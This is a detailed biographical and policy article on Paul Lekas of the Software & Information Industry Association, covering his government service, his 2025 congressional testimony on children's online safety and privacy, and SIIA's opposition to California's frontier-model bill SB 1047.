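# Paul Lekas: his career in law and government and his public policy work at the Software &amp; Information Industry Association

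## Legal training and government service before 2021

Paul Lekas is an American lawyer who runs public policy and government affairs at the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association. He appears in reporting on AI law because he speaks for software, data, publishing and education technology companies. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of the largest frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each law defines them differently. The debate has since moved to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. It also covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests advanced AI and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

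By 2026 Lekas was SIIA's Executive Vice President for Global Public Policy and Government Affairs, according to *Paul Lekas*, his speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Most accounts of his career are similar biographies that he or his employers supplied. Official documents show that he worked at the Department of Defense and on the staff of two national commissions, but they seldom describe what he did there.

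### Harvard and private practice

Lekas earned a bachelor's degree (A.B.) and a law degree (J.D.) from Harvard. He graduated magna cum laude in Social Studies, according to his profile on The Org, a site that compiles company organisation charts.

Lekas practised law for eleven years in New York and Washington. SIIA's 2021 announcement of his appointment named two of his firms, WilmerHale and Shearman & Sterling, both large corporate practices, and listed his work as investigations, litigation, crisis response and technology issues. The fullest biography, from SIIA's financial data division, FISD, lists his clients as Fortune 500 companies, executives and committees of company boards, and mentions a steady pro bono practice. Board committees typically hire their own outside lawyers when directors want an inquiry that management does not control. Much of that work stays confidential, which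 may be why none of the biographies names a case.

### The Department of Defense

FISD says he spent seven years in government before joining SIIA, so he would have arrived at the Department of Defense in about 2014. His first post there was Special Counsel to the General Counsel. The General Counsel is the department's chief legal officer by statute and the senior legal adviser to the Secretary of Defense, as Jennifer O'Connor wrote in answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2016) as the nominee for the job. The lawyers under the General Counsel advise the whole department except the military departments, the combatant commands and the Inspector General's office, according to the Department of War's *DoW General Counsel* (the department adopted that name in 2025).

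Oona Hathaway (2021), a Yale law professor who also held the title of Special Counsel, in 2014–2015, writes that she had a top-secret clearance and took part in legal decisions on national security. The 2016 Plum Book, the government's directory of posts open to political appointment, lists Lekas as Special Counsel under O'Connor (Government Publishing Office [GPO], 2016). His was a Schedule C appointment, a category for staff who work closely with senior political appointees and are hired without competition. It was the only Schedule C post among the ten posts listed for the office, and its grade was GS-15, the top of the ordinary civil-service pay scale.

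The directory does not list Lekas as Deputy General Counsel (Legal Counsel), the more senior post that most of his biographies mention first. He was promoted to that post later, and Just Security's *Paul Lekas*, his guest author page at the online journal of national security law, gives the two jobs in the same order.

Today the Deputy General Counsel (Legal Counsel) handles novel and complex matters for the department's leadership, especially litigation, information law, security clearances and the department's media operations. The holder also supervises five offices or officials, including the chief prosecutor for the military commissions at Guantanamo Bay and the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, according to the Department of War's *Legal Counsel*. The post may have been somewhat different when Lekas held it. FISD says he oversaw four unnamed offices and handled sensitive litigation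 and investigations, crisis response, privacy and civil liberties, cybersecurity and the law of war. He also worked with White House officials and other agencies on the government's legal positions in military and intelligence matters.

In October 2016, the Department of Defense was offering its Law of War Manual, issued in June 2015 and updated in May 2016, on the General Counsel's website. It was also hiring lawyers, for terms of up to three years, to help defend the government against more than 200 habeas corpus petitions, in which Guantanamo detainees asked a federal court in Washington to rule on whether their detention was lawful. The manual and the litigation both fall within the subjects in Lekas's biography, but neither is listed there as his own work. A Special Counsel in an office of that size could have had much or little to do with them.

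### The commission on military, national and public service

Lekas moved from the Pentagon to the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, a temporary body that Congress created in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. Congress required it to review the Selective Service System, under which young men register for a possible draft, and to find ways of getting more Americans into military, national and public service. "National service" here covers civilian programmes outside government employment, such as AmeriCorps, and "public service" means civilian jobs in government. The president and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose the 11 commissioners.

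*Inspired to Serve* (2020), the final report of the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, names Lekas as General Counsel, heading a small legal office with a deputy, a senior legal counsel, two attorney advisers and a senior legislative counsel. By then the commission had visited 22 states, consulted more than 530 organisations and received over 4,300 public comments. After an interim report in January 2019, it presented specific policy options to 68 panelists at 14 public hearings. Any recommendation then needed the support of at least eight commissioners.

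The commission adopted 49 recommendations. The most disputed would extend draft registration to women between 18 and 26, so that the country could draw on everyone's talents in a national emergency. The commission also recommended a White House council to coordinate all three kinds of service and a million federally supported service-year places annually by 2031, more than ten times the number in 2020. To address the government's shortage of technical staff, it proposed a civilian cybersecurity reserve, faster hiring, and a Public Service Corps at universities, modelled on the military's officer training programme.

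The report went to the president and Congress on March 25, 2020, according to one commissioner in the Rumsfeld Foundation's *In Need of Great Public Servants*. The proposal on women has not been adopted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes a regulation under which the government will automatically register men between 18 and 25 from December 2026.

FISD says that Lekas guided the commission's government affairs strategy and "led the development of innovative legislative and policy recommendations". This may overstate his role, since the commission had a separate director of government affairs and a separate director of research and analysis, whose staff included team leads for each kind of service. The legislative part of the claim is easier to credit. Alongside its report, the commission published a volume of draft legislation for the recommendations that needed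 new law or changes to existing law, and such drafting is ordinary work for a general counsel's office with a legislative specialist on its staff. The report does not name the drafters. The commission's mandate expired on September 18, 2020.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

His last government employer was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), his first post devoted entirely to AI. Congress set up NSCAI in 2018 as an independent advisory body that could recommend laws and policies but not make them. In a memo, the commission argued that the government had to organise, fund and train itself to use AI, and to do so ethically and in partnership with companies, universities and other countries (NSCAI, 2020).

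In a statement that CNAS (2019) published, the commission's co-chairs described four working groups, which covered AI research, national security applications, the workforce, and international cooperation and competitiveness, and special projects on ethics, data and other questions that cut across them. Federal agencies lent the commission both civilian and military staff, as its executive director recalls in NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. The commission also produced work before its final report came out in 2021. The memo dates from July 2020, and NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* followed, with a section titled "Marshal Global AI Cooperation & Ethics".

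SIIA says Lekas was Director of Research and Analysis and Senior Legal and Strategy Advisor at NSCAI. NSCAI's *Staff List* lists him among 29 people in the research and analysis group but gives none of them a title and names no head of the group, so it neither confirms nor rules out that he led it. The commission's General Counsel was Michael Lueptow, not Lekas.

The biographies agree fairly well on the substance of his work. FISD says he led work on AI and other new technologies "to promote innovation, marshal international cooperation, and protect core democratic values", while The Org says more narrowly that he developed recommendations on international AI policy. The chapter of the final report closest to The Org's description is the one summarised in NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, but it has no staff byline and the recommendations are the commission's.

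The chapter starts from the premise that the United States cannot counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone. The commission was concerned that Chinese firms were competing with Western ones for world markets. It also worried about the countries that buy Chinese digital infrastructure, because China gains leverage over them. The technology can help repressive governments tighten their control, and it may tempt democratic governments to use it in ways that weaken their democracy. If allies then split over technology, they would lose their collective influence over norms and technical standards.

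To prevent this, the commission wanted the White House to put the State Department in charge of an International Science and Technology Strategy, which would cover the foreign side of a wider national technology strategy. This was part of the programme in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. The paper treats AI as a new and central part of competition between states and calls on the government to organise itself to win.

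The main tool abroad would be an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries, which would coordinate policy in seven areas, including technical standards, joint research, data-sharing, export controls and the screening of foreign investment. Its members would also launch an International Digital Democracy Initiative to align their foreign aid, so that other countries could afford AI and networks built around openness, privacy, security and reliability. The commission thought principles alone would not be enough, citing a forecast that the world needed $8.9 trillion of telecommunications investment over about 20 years and was on course to fall $1 trillion short. Countries that need a network will buy one from somebody, so the coalition had to offer a competitive alternative to the Chinese product.

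The commission proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute based in the United States, which would pay the start-up costs. The National Science Foundation would be the institute's anchor partner, and foreign researchers would enter on existing visas. Allies could pool money and talent there, and the institute would look for ways around the legal obstacles to sharing data across borders.

The remaining proposal concerned the State Department. No official there clearly led on emerging technology, and allies were often unsure which senior official to approach about AI, 5G or quantum computing.

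The commission wanted Congress to fund a redesign of the department's structure and culture. Together, these proposals form a foreign policy programme and include little about what American law should require of companies that develop AI.

### The Biden-Harris transition

Lekas also served on the legal team of the Biden-Harris transition, which prepared the new administration to take office in January 2021. FISD and *Paul Lekas*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), both list the role. The Org adds that he advised on national security and foreign policy. The biographies mention no post in the administration itself. Later in 2021, SIIA hired him from NSCAI as Senior Vice President for Global Public Policy.

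## The SIIA post and its work on privacy, child safety and cybersecurity

Lekas joined SIIA in August 2021, according to The Org, and has led its policy work since then. *Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online* (Lekas, 2025), his written testimony to a House subcommittee, describes SIIA's members as publishers, education software companies, leading developers of AI models, cloud providers, data analytics firms and suppliers of legal and financial information. SIIA's newsletter for August and September 2025 lists Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as members, along with textbook publishers such as Pearson and McGraw Hill. Several of the child safety bills on which Lekas has testified would apply directly to those four technology companies.

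SIIA claimed more than 450 members in 2021. A biography of Lekas for the CES trade show, online by January 2025, gives "over 350 companies", but he told Congress that December that SIIA represented nearly 400 organisations, and his ITIF speaker page gives over 375 in 2026. These figures suggest a drop of about a sixth since 2021, but this is only approximate because biographies go out of date and SIIA may not always count the same way.

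Lekas was promoted from Senior Vice President to Executive Vice President in the autumn of 2025. A statement of October 14 still gives his earlier title, but SIIA's newsletter for that month lists him as Executive Vice President, the title he used before Congress on December 2.

The head of policy sets SIIA's overall strategy, develops its positions and deals with governments in the United States and abroad. The portfolio includes AI, privacy, cybersecurity, education technology, digital trade, competition and intellectual property. The October newsletter lists ten policy staff besides Lekas and SIIA's president, Chris Mohr. Most have their own subject, and two work on state legislation.

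Much of the work is filing comments and joining other groups' letters. According to SIIA's November 2025 newsletter, that month the team held an event on Capitol Hill about AI in finance and sent comments to the Department of Energy, the US Trade Representative, the European Commission and South Africa's competition authority. It also joined two court briefs on patent procedure. Lekas spoke at Catholic University, the Hudson Institute and the Future of Privacy Forum. He sits on advisory panels or task forces for several organisations, including the OECD and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

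### The House hearing on child safety

On December 2, 2025, Lekas testified before the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, which was considering 19 bills to protect children online. The best known was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make platforms add safeguards and parental controls for minors. Another, COPPA 2.0, would update the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which generally requires services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. The Senate approved versions of both in 2024, but K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that the House versions would override state laws that might protect children better. The audience included parents whose children had died after encountering drug dealers, bullies or dangerous challenges on social media.

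Lekas based his testimony on SIIA's 2024 Child and Teen Privacy and Safety Principles. Under these principles, companies would collect as little data about minors as possible, assess risks in writing and give families simple controls. They would also stop targeting advertisements at under-18s based on their online behaviour, though they could still choose advertisements by a child's age or location. This is a significant concession from an association that represents Google and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising. When Russell Fry, a Republican member, asked about voluntary best practices, Lekas said that some companies would raise their standards on their own but others probably would not, so Congress had to act.

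### Free speech and the duty of care

The Senate's version of KOSA would impose a duty of care, a general obligation on platforms to protect minors from harm. Lekas argued that such a vague duty would probably violate the First Amendment. To comply, a platform would have to decide which material is harmful to minors, so the law would regulate speech based on its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as protecting children, and uses the least restrictive means. Federal child safety laws have failed the second requirement before because they also kept adults from lawful material.

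Drawing on two recent rulings, Lekas concluded that Congress should regulate data practices and design features, but not content. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial sites with sexually explicit material. Lekas thought the ruling was unlikely to extend to general social media. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to assess and reduce the risk of "harm" to children.

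A third ruling, a week before the hearing, was less helpful to him. Another appeals court voted two to one to let Florida enforce a law that bars children under 14 from having accounts on platforms with "addictive features". The majority considered the law content-neutral. Lekas told Congress that the dissenting judge had the better argument. SIIA had filed a brief against the law, objecting that it singled out services for common design features such as infinite scroll and push notifications.

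This is somewhat at odds with his advice to regulate design. The two positions can be reconciled, since the Florida law shuts children out of a service altogether, but SIIA would evidently not accept every law written around design. It has stayed active in such cases, filing a joint brief with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in August 2026 in *Patterson v. Meta*, a free speech case about algorithms, as Jones (2026) reported in *CCIA, SIIA File Joint Amicus Brief on Algorithms Involved in Free Speech*.

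Another witness, Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, called the industry's privacy and speech objections "a farce", according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025), a record of the hearing. He read the Supreme Court's ruling on TikTok as allowing rules for platforms whose main purpose is unrelated to speech. Kim Schrier, a Democrat who had co-led the earlier House bill, said the new KOSA was "toothless" without the duty of care. Her colleague Kathy Castor called the House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 a gift to big technology companies. Joann Bogard, whose son died at 15 after attempting a "choking challenge", also wanted the Senate version.

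Lekas had less expected support from Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. She said the Senate bill would make platforms guess what the government considered harmful, and that they might remove material for LGBTQ teenagers as a result. She preferred the House version, which mostly limits the duty to categories of content that are already illegal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who used to run an app company, objected that an undefined duty leaves courts to decide, for example, how fast a platform must remove a bullying post.

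Ruane's support strengthens the constitutional argument, because she opposed Lekas on preemption and private lawsuits at the same hearing. But it does not resolve Schrier's complaint, since a law can survive in court and still do little for children.

### Age verification

Lekas's argument about age verification relied more on security than on free speech. A service cannot identify its under-age users without checking everyone, so it has to collect sensitive data from adults too, and that data attracts thieves. He cited a breach that exposed 70,000 government-issued IDs at an outside company that checked ages for the chat platform Discord. Small companies may be less able to protect such data. People may also avoid lawful but sensitive material if they have to prove who they are.

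Lekas accepted age verification for sites with a significant amount of sexually explicit material. For other services he preferred parental controls and age estimation, in which software infers an age range from a person's face or behaviour. He acknowledged that estimation is less certain than verification and can be biased, but thought it suitable for low-risk services and for deciding when a stronger check is needed.

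Obernolte agreed about the danger but proposed instead that the phone's operating system verify each user's age once and send each app a signal. If every app verified ages itself, he argued, a user with a hundred apps would hand over the same private information a hundred times. Thayer, who supported a bill to require app stores to verify ages, said that Apple and Google already had the necessary data and could pass on an encrypted age signal.

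This is a good reply to Lekas's point about repeated collection, but it does not help with anonymity and would put the burden on two of SIIA's members. The Discord breach does not count against it, because an outside contractor held the data. Ruane's criticism also applied to Lekas's alternative. She said that every form of age assurance involves collecting or processing more sensitive data, and that some methods work worse for people who are not white.

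In June 2026 CCIA asked the Supreme Court to undo an appeals court ruling that let Texas go ahead with its app store law, according to Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law*.

### School records and data brokers

When a school hires a software company, two federal laws can cover the same pupil's data. COPPA governs what online services collect from young children, and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs student records. Lekas explained that FERPA lets the company use the data only for the educational purpose for which the school disclosed it, while COPPA has no such limit. He asked Congress to add the limit to COPPA, as COPPA 2.0 would do. This would give SIIA's education members a clearer rule and pupils' data stricter protection.

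None of the other witnesses disputed this, though the limit would not by itself prevent breaches. Breaches at PowerSchool and Illuminate Education, which both store student records, had exposed the data of millions of pupils in recent years, K-12 Dive noted. Castor and Ruane had a different complaint about COPPA 2.0. The House version would hold most companies responsible only if they actually knew a user was a child, and Ruane wanted a standard that did not let them avoid finding out.

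Lekas more directly opposed one bill in the package, the Don't Sell Kids Data Act, sponsored by the Democrat Frank Pallone. It would stop data brokers from selling minors' data and let families have existing records deleted. Lekas objected that the bill had no exemptions and listed ten current uses of such data, including car insurance for teenage drivers, financial aid, protection against identity theft and the tracing of human trafficking. He told the subcommittee that other federal privacy laws already protect much of this data.

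Pallone answered that children should reach adulthood without "a detailed dossier" on them. Of the uses on Lekas's list, financial aid plainly helps students, but military recruitment and college marketing mainly serve the institutions that buy the data. A list of exemptions could protect the uses that help students without protecting the others. SIIA has preferred to distinguish between companies. Its data stewardship practices of June 2025 are meant to help lawmakers tell responsible firms from bad ones, according to its newsletter for that month. Some SIIA members supply data about minors, so the association has a direct interest in how lawmakers make that distinction.

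### Preemption and private lawsuits

Lekas wanted a federal child safety law to replace state laws. He said that the internet does not stop at state lines, and that differing rules confuse families as well as companies. The dispute at the hearing was mostly over how much state law a federal law should displace. Many of the House bills would displace any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Conflict preemption, the narrower alternative, overrides a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one.

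Ruane said the broad wording could override state privacy and consumer protection laws, and even ordinary injury claims, insofar as they protect children. Texas, for example, treats all children's data as sensitive, a stricter standard than COPPA's. Thayer supported a national standard but also preferred conflict preemption. Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said legislators in his state were asking why Congress would set a ceiling on protection rather than a floor. Obernolte agreed with Lekas, arguing that once Congress has struck a balance, fifty variations on it mainly burden "two people in a garage" starting a company.

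Fry pressed Lekas to say whether he preferred the House wording to the Senate's. According to Hendrix, Lekas replied that SIIA was still reviewing the language with its members, and repeated that there had to be a strong national standard. SIIA thus supported a national standard but had not yet settled on its scope, which was the part in dispute. SIIA makes a similar argument about state laws on frontier models.

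Lekas also opposed a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking a statute. In his written testimony, he warned of "cottage industries of litigation" over violations that had hurt nobody. He told the subcommittee that the threat of suits makes companies minimise their legal risk when they should be serving users, and that the costs fall hardest on small firms. He cited Illinois's law on biometric data as an example. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to enforce the children's laws instead.

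Robin Kelly, a Democrat, asked each witness whether Congress should set damages high enough to hurt companies financially. Lekas answered that "a showing of harm" was needed. The other three witnesses favoured substantial penalties, and Ruane said the FTC's recent $10 million settlement with Disney was negligible for a $200 billion company. She called private lawsuits a "force multiplier" for families. Obernolte disagreed, saying that California's law on private enforcement of labour rules had forced small businesses in his district to close.

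The objection that public enforcement is weak was especially strong in December 2025. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, said that its chairman was cutting the staff to the lowest level in ten years. State attorneys general could still act under the House bills. Lekas also said that people who had truly been harmed should have some recourse, but enforcement by public officials alone gives them no claim of their own under the statute. A right to sue that required proof of injury would address his main objection, though not his worry about legal costs.

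### California's chatbot bills

That autumn, California had weighed two bills that took different approaches to regulating companion chatbots, AI systems that can form a kind of relationship with the user. The stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering them to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. SB 243 mostly requires disclosure and precautions. Operators must tell users that the software is not human and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, with further notices and limits on sexual material for users they know to be minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs Bill Imposing Rules on Chatbots* (2025).

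SIIA asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto AB 1064 because its broad definition of a companion chatbot could restrict tools for education, job training and access to information. Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 243, which became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Lekas welcomed the governor's approach in a statement the next day. SIIA wrote in its summary that SB 243 provides transparency and safeguards "without stifling innovation or raising significant constitutional questions". A year earlier, Lekas had applauded Newsom's veto of AB 1949, another California bill concerning children.

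In July 2025 CCIA (2025) complained that the draft of SB 243 covered everyday AI tools and allowed private lawsuits over minor violations, such as a brief delay in a notice. Several technology groups first opposed both SB 243 and AB 1064, then backed SB 243 as the alternative after winning significant concessions. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed the bill's veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign.

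AB 1064 would have kept a chatbot from children until its maker could rule out foreseeable harm, which is hard to do for a system that can produce almost any text. SB 243 lets children use chatbots but leaves them at risk if the precautions fail. SIIA's concern about educational tools was a reasonable objection to AB 1064's definition, but a narrower definition might have addressed it.

SIIA had set up a working group on chatbots before Newsom decided. By December it was preparing its own guidelines, the CHAT SAFE Principles, which Lekas recommended to Congress as a model. They cover disclosure, harm mitigation, accountability, reliability, security and privacy, and adaptability.

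### A general privacy law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on consumer privacy. Pallone said at the December hearing that children would remain exposed without one, because companies could keep collecting and selling everyone's data. SIIA also wants a federal law, but largely because state laws differ. In comments to the Justice Department in 2025, it argued that differing state laws on privacy, AI and content moderation impose high compliance costs, and it called for federal preemption.

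John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill of this kind, the SECURE Data Act, on April 22, 2026. It grew out of a working group that House Republicans set up in February 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero in *SECURE Data Act*. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the bill for its uniform national standard and predictable enforcement (Crenshaw, 2026, *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*).

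California's privacy agency opposed the bill's preemption of state law, and a civil rights group warned that states could no longer prevent discrimination by algorithms in hiring and tenant screening, according to Tech Policy Press' *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Critics also called the bill's data minimisation rule ineffective, because a company could still collect data for any purpose it disclosed in its privacy policy. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Fitzgerald (2026) argued in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn't it* that a federal law must itself limit the collection and use of personal data.

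Consumers lose little from preemption if the national standard is as strong as the state laws it replaces. It is unlikely to be that strong if companies can satisfy its minimisation rule by rewriting their privacy policies. The bill was still in committee when the House held a hearing on June 3, 2026.

### Cybersecurity

SIIA's cybersecurity work has been less divisive. Its main cause in 2025 was the renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about threats with the government without fear of liability. Because of concerns about the powers the law granted, Congress had set it to expire on September 30, 2025 (Lawfare, 2025).

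SIIA supported a renewal bill in the House and joined a letter to Congress from several industries, but the law lapsed. In October SIIA called for urgent renewal and endorsed a bill by Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. Congress later extended the law, but only to September 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*. SIIA also endorsed the PILLAR Act, which would renew federal cybersecurity grants to state and local governments. The House passed it in November 2025.

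In October 2025, SIIA joined other industry groups in asking the Justice Department to use a clause of the US-UK Data Access Agreement to protect American companies' encryption from interference by foreign governments. SIIA says it was also among nearly 60 organisations that endorsed a statement the following month urging governments to protect strong encryption.

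## The case against California's SB 1047 in 2024

Lekas asked Congress for new laws on children's privacy and safety, but he asked California to wait on legislation for frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the bill went through ten amended versions by late August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Some of SIIA's objections were fairer to one version than to another.

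### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power. It also covered models that a company made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the main threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill would mostly have applied to the next generation of models.

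The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar severity.

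Before training a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the bill would legally protect employees who reported dangers.

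The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

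### The spring letters

SIIA opposed the bill by April 2, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It joined seven other organisations in what was apparently the first coalition letter. SIIA's summary says the groups wanted federal rules instead, and objected to vague definitions, a new state regulator and harsh penalties. They also thought it unrealistic to make developers certify a model's safety before training it.

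The early text did require something like this. Before training a model, developers had to determine whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, called a later version of this provision a catch-22 that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. That was an exaggeration, because a developer that could not give the assurance could still train the model under safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. But the Assembly committee also found it confusing to assess a model "before it exists", and its amendments removed the provision in June.

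SIIA joined another letter about the bill's April 30 version. According to SIIA's summary, the signatories objected to criminal liability and to regulating the technology rather than its high-risk applications. They also argued that the bill could make Californians less safe by holding back AI that might protect them from dangerous models built elsewhere. These were coalition positions, but Lekas made most of the same points under his own name that summer.

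### From the op-ed to the veto request

On August 8 the *Los Angeles Times* published opposing pieces on the bill by Lekas and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. Last supported the bill as a user of other companies' models. Lekas wrote about the July 3 version, which was stricter than the one the Legislature passed. The July version required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

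Wiener amended the bill a week later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury and the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, though a supervisory board remained. He also limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

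Anthropic had asked for that last change, and it made the bill much less protective, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Brookings says the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before harm was imminent. The final text is less clear, since it ties penalties to harm but lists court orders separately, without requiring harm.

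Lekas responded in a statement that SIIA published the following week. He recognised "positive changes", without specifying them, but said the bill would still burden innovators and could fragment AI regulation. He asked lawmakers to "hit pause" and to put resources into the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) was harsher, telling legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

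The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. The next day SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association asked Governor Newsom to reject it, in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024). The letter carries the two associations' names, not Lekas's, but parts of it follow his op-ed almost word for word.

### Could developers foresee every misuse?

Lekas's main argument was that SB 1047 would in effect force developers to "anticipate and mitigate every possible way that their models might be misused". He was right that this would be impossible, but the bill did not require it, even before it was amended in August. The duty covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm, and the California Legislature's text of June 5 specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings counted the same claim, made by other critics, among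 the misrepresentations of the bill.

The amendments weakened the argument further by introducing a standard of reasonable care. That standard depends on what a sensible developer would have done, so a developer would not normally be liable for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Brookings thought the change probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, because courts have applied the standard for centuries. SIIA still told Newsom on August 30 that developers would have to "attempt the impossible", and did not mention the new standard.

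A better version of this objection concerned models that other people modify. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone else fine-tuned it with at least 3×10^25 operations. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It noted that OpenAI's models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples.

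The problem is worst for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The August amendments limited liability to harms that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled, and exempted people who spent under $10 million on fine-tuning from developers' duties. But the original developer still had to test for dangerous modifications by others. The California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not rule out such misuse.

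Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, replied to this objection in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (*The Nation*, 2024), though he was answering members of Congress, not Lekas. He wrote that the bill created no liability merely because someone had misused a model, and that no other industry may sell products with unreasonable risks of critical harm unless a law exempts it. This is a good defence of having the duty, but the developer of an open model still could not learn from it what a jury would consider reasonable. On that point, the objection still applied after the bill was amended.

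Lekas's point about criminal liability was stronger, at least formally. He praised federal oversight for working "without the specter of civil and criminal liability", and on August 8 the bill still included the penalty of perjury. The practical danger was small, because prosecutors would have had to prove that someone had willfully said something they knew was false. The August amendments removed the penalty, and SIIA's veto request mentions only legal liability in general.

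### The missing standards

The veto request expands on a sentence in Lekas's earlier op-ed, which said there were no universally accepted technical standards for measuring and reducing the risks of frontier models. SIIA argued that the bill was based on the assumption that developers could assure the safety of their models if they faced liability, and that this required knowing how to measure the risk. It said measurement science was still "in its infancy" and that the AI Safety Institute should develop it first.

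The premise was largely correct. Brookings agreed that it was hard to find out everything a frontier model can do and that best practices for doing so were still developing. The argument was stronger against earlier versions of the bill, since the June 5 text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including industry practices and guidance from NIST. Later versions only required them to consider such guidance.

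The final bill did not need an agreed measure of risk in the way SIIA suggested. Each developer would write its own protocol, and a court could compare it with those of companies making similarly powerful models. The court could therefore find a company careless for doing much less testing than its competitors, even if none of them could put a number on the risk. Negligence law often works this way in new industries.

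Annual audits were harder to defend on this ground because auditors need standards to audit against. Critics said the audits would make companies liable under best practices that did not yet exist, according to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). Kohler and Klaus replied that independent audits could help such standards develop. They also pointed out that AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, so companies would still have to guess what courts would expect if the bill were vetoed.

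### Harmful uses and lost tools

Lekas wanted the law to target people who use AI "for nefarious purposes" and foreseeable harms such as predictive policing based on biased data. He cited laws in five states, including California, against sexual deepfakes of real people and on AI in election advertising. He compared SB 1047 to stopping production of a medicine because someone had taken it illegally or overdosed.

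Last also used medicines as an example, but argued the other side, noting that drug makers, like makers of cars and aircraft, have to test their products before selling them. He added that cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons are already crimes, so another law against bad actors would add little. For harms of this size, prevention matters more than punishment, so the comparison with medicines probably helps Last more than Lekas. Lekas's approach makes more sense for harms like deepfakes, where the offender is often the person best placed to prevent the harm. The amendments did not resolve this disagreement, because a bill about developers' precautions could not become a bill about users without being rewritten from scratch.

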